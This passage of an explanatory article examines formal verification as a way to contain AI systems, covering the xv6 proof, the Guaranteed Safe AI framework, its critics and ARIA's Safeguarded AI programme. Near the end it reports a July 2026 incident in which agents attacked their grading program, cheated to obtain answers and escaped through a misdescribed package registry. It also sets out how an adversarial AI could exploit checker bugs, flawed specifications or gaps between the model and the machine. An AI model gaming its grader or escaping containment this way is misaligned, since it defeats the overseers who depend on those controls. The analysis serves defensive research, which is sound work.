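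The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy this, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich recommend running the system to check that it responds. The theorem also covers unverified programs. If a user runs one in xv6's sandbox, it can't corrupt the kernel, and it can change files only through access it had when it started.

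A company could contain an AI agent this way, but it would first need to read the limitations. The proof doesn't cover information leaks between processes, so one program might still learn another's secrets. It also relies on Rocq, the processor description, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's models of memory and devices. The theorem doesn't apply to a chip that reorders its memory operations in ways the model excludes.

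### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan to use such proofs for AI comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
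- a verifier, which provides a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The verifier needs less trust than the world model or the specification, because it supplies a certificate that other people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is difficult. A rule such as "never harm a human" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Researchers have proposed some, but neither concept is easy to formalise in general. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications, and letting society decide what level of risk is acceptable.

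The world model doesn't have to match reality exactly. If the model allows everything the real system can do, and nothing the model allows is an escape, then the real system can't escape either. Engineers can therefore leave details open, for example by allowing every possible network delay instead of predicting the actual one. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of caution wherever feasible. In the July 2026 escape, the model of the package registry allowed less than the real registry could do. But a model that allows too much will include escapes that could never happen in reality, and then no proof of safety exists.

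Doubt about the world model limits any numerical guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall upper bound on the probability of harm is then about 1%. A probability distribution over several models helps only with the alternatives that someone has thought of.

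Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the framework can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough would be very hard. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* points out that even computers have this problem. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that it changes bits in neighbouring ones, which most models of a chip rule out. An engineer can add such effects to the model, but that makes the theorem longer and harder to review.

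*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by a supporter of formal methods, raises another objection, calling it a "nonstarter" to prove things directly about a trained network. In one attempt, on a toy problem in a toy network, the resources needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width multiplied them by nearly eight. On this view, people should instead verify the software around the AI system, such as its sandbox.

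Defenders of the framework accept many of these difficulties, but they expect AI to become much better at mathematics and think more powerful adversaries will make proofs necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing relies on strong assumptions of its own, especially that test conditions resemble those in use. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

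Two years on, the xv6 proof shows that the defenders were right about AI's mathematical ability. But Dickson's objection is about missing knowledge, and a better prover can't make up for not knowing how a disease spreads or how people will react to a product. The objection is strong against guarantees like "no human comes to harm". It is much weaker against "this program never writes outside its folder", because people designed the program's whole environment and can describe most of it.

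### Where ARIA's programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has moved in the same direction. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under Dalrymple with the aims of demonstrating guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains, and building agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI because it expected ordinary progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon.

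Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for AI-written proofs and on cybersecurity. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, and some of these projects aim to contain AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

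Ammann's plan identifies the statement as the weaker link. As AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need better ways to write and audit them. The programme's call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions about the underlying system may fail in use. ARIA therefore pairs the teams that build verified software with an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers spend a week trying to break the result, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the outcome. ARIA also invites projects to verify proof checkers, because it expects AI-driven proof search to find their flaws.

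ARIA's proofs cover only attacks that work by sending data to a computer. The call excludes attacks that trick people, exploit a badly configured system or tamper with the supply chain. ARIA estimates that the covered attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. So even if every verified system worked perfectly, most of the current damage would remain, because it comes from attacks outside the model.

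### Does the evidence rank the links?

The evidence doesn't show which links fail most often in general, because most searches examined only one. Gopinathan's fuzzers ran a compiled program, so they couldn't have detected a badly written theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined statements, and the people who found Lean's kernel bugs were mostly examining kernels. All of these searches found flaws. Fonseca's team examined every link and traced only two of 16 bugs to the verification tools, but this is a small sample from 2017, before anyone had strong AI models to search for kernel bugs.

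For honest mistakes, the statement and the model are clearly weaker links than the checker. An engineer can forget an assumption or misuse subtraction without noticing, but triggering the kernel bugs of September 2026 required deliberately constructed input.

Whether the checker or the statement is the weaker link against an adversary depends on what the adversary controls. An AI system that supplies only the proof can look for a bug in the checker or for a mistake that makes the statement easy to prove. Rechecking the proof with several kernels helps against checker bugs but not against a mistaken statement, since every sound kernel will accept a valid proof of it. If the system also writes the specification, it can introduce the mistake itself and doesn't need a checker bug. An agent already running inside the sandbox doesn't need to fool the checker, because for as long as it runs it can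 look for behavior of the real machine that the formal model of the machine leaves out.

The July 2026 incident involved more than one of these weaknesses. Kang and Kim report that the agents first attacked the program that graded their tasks, which was the verifier in that test, and that most of them had already obtained the answer by cheating. The agents then escaped through the registry, where the model was wrong.

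Some repairs also help more widely than others. A corrected definition in a shared library helps everyone who uses the library, just as a kernel fix helps everyone who uses the kernel. But the match between model and machine has to be checked for every deployment, and again whenever someone changes the hardware or the network. A company that already rechecks its proofs with several up-to-date kernels will therefore usually gain more from looking for flaws in its own specification and deployed system than from adding another kernel. A company that relies on one outdated kernel to check proofs from an untrusted AI system should fix that first.

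ARIA's attackers could provide better evidence than any of these studies, because they can examine the statement, the assumptions and the running system together. If their reports record which link each successful attack exploited and how much work it took, readers could compare the links fairly in at least eight systems.
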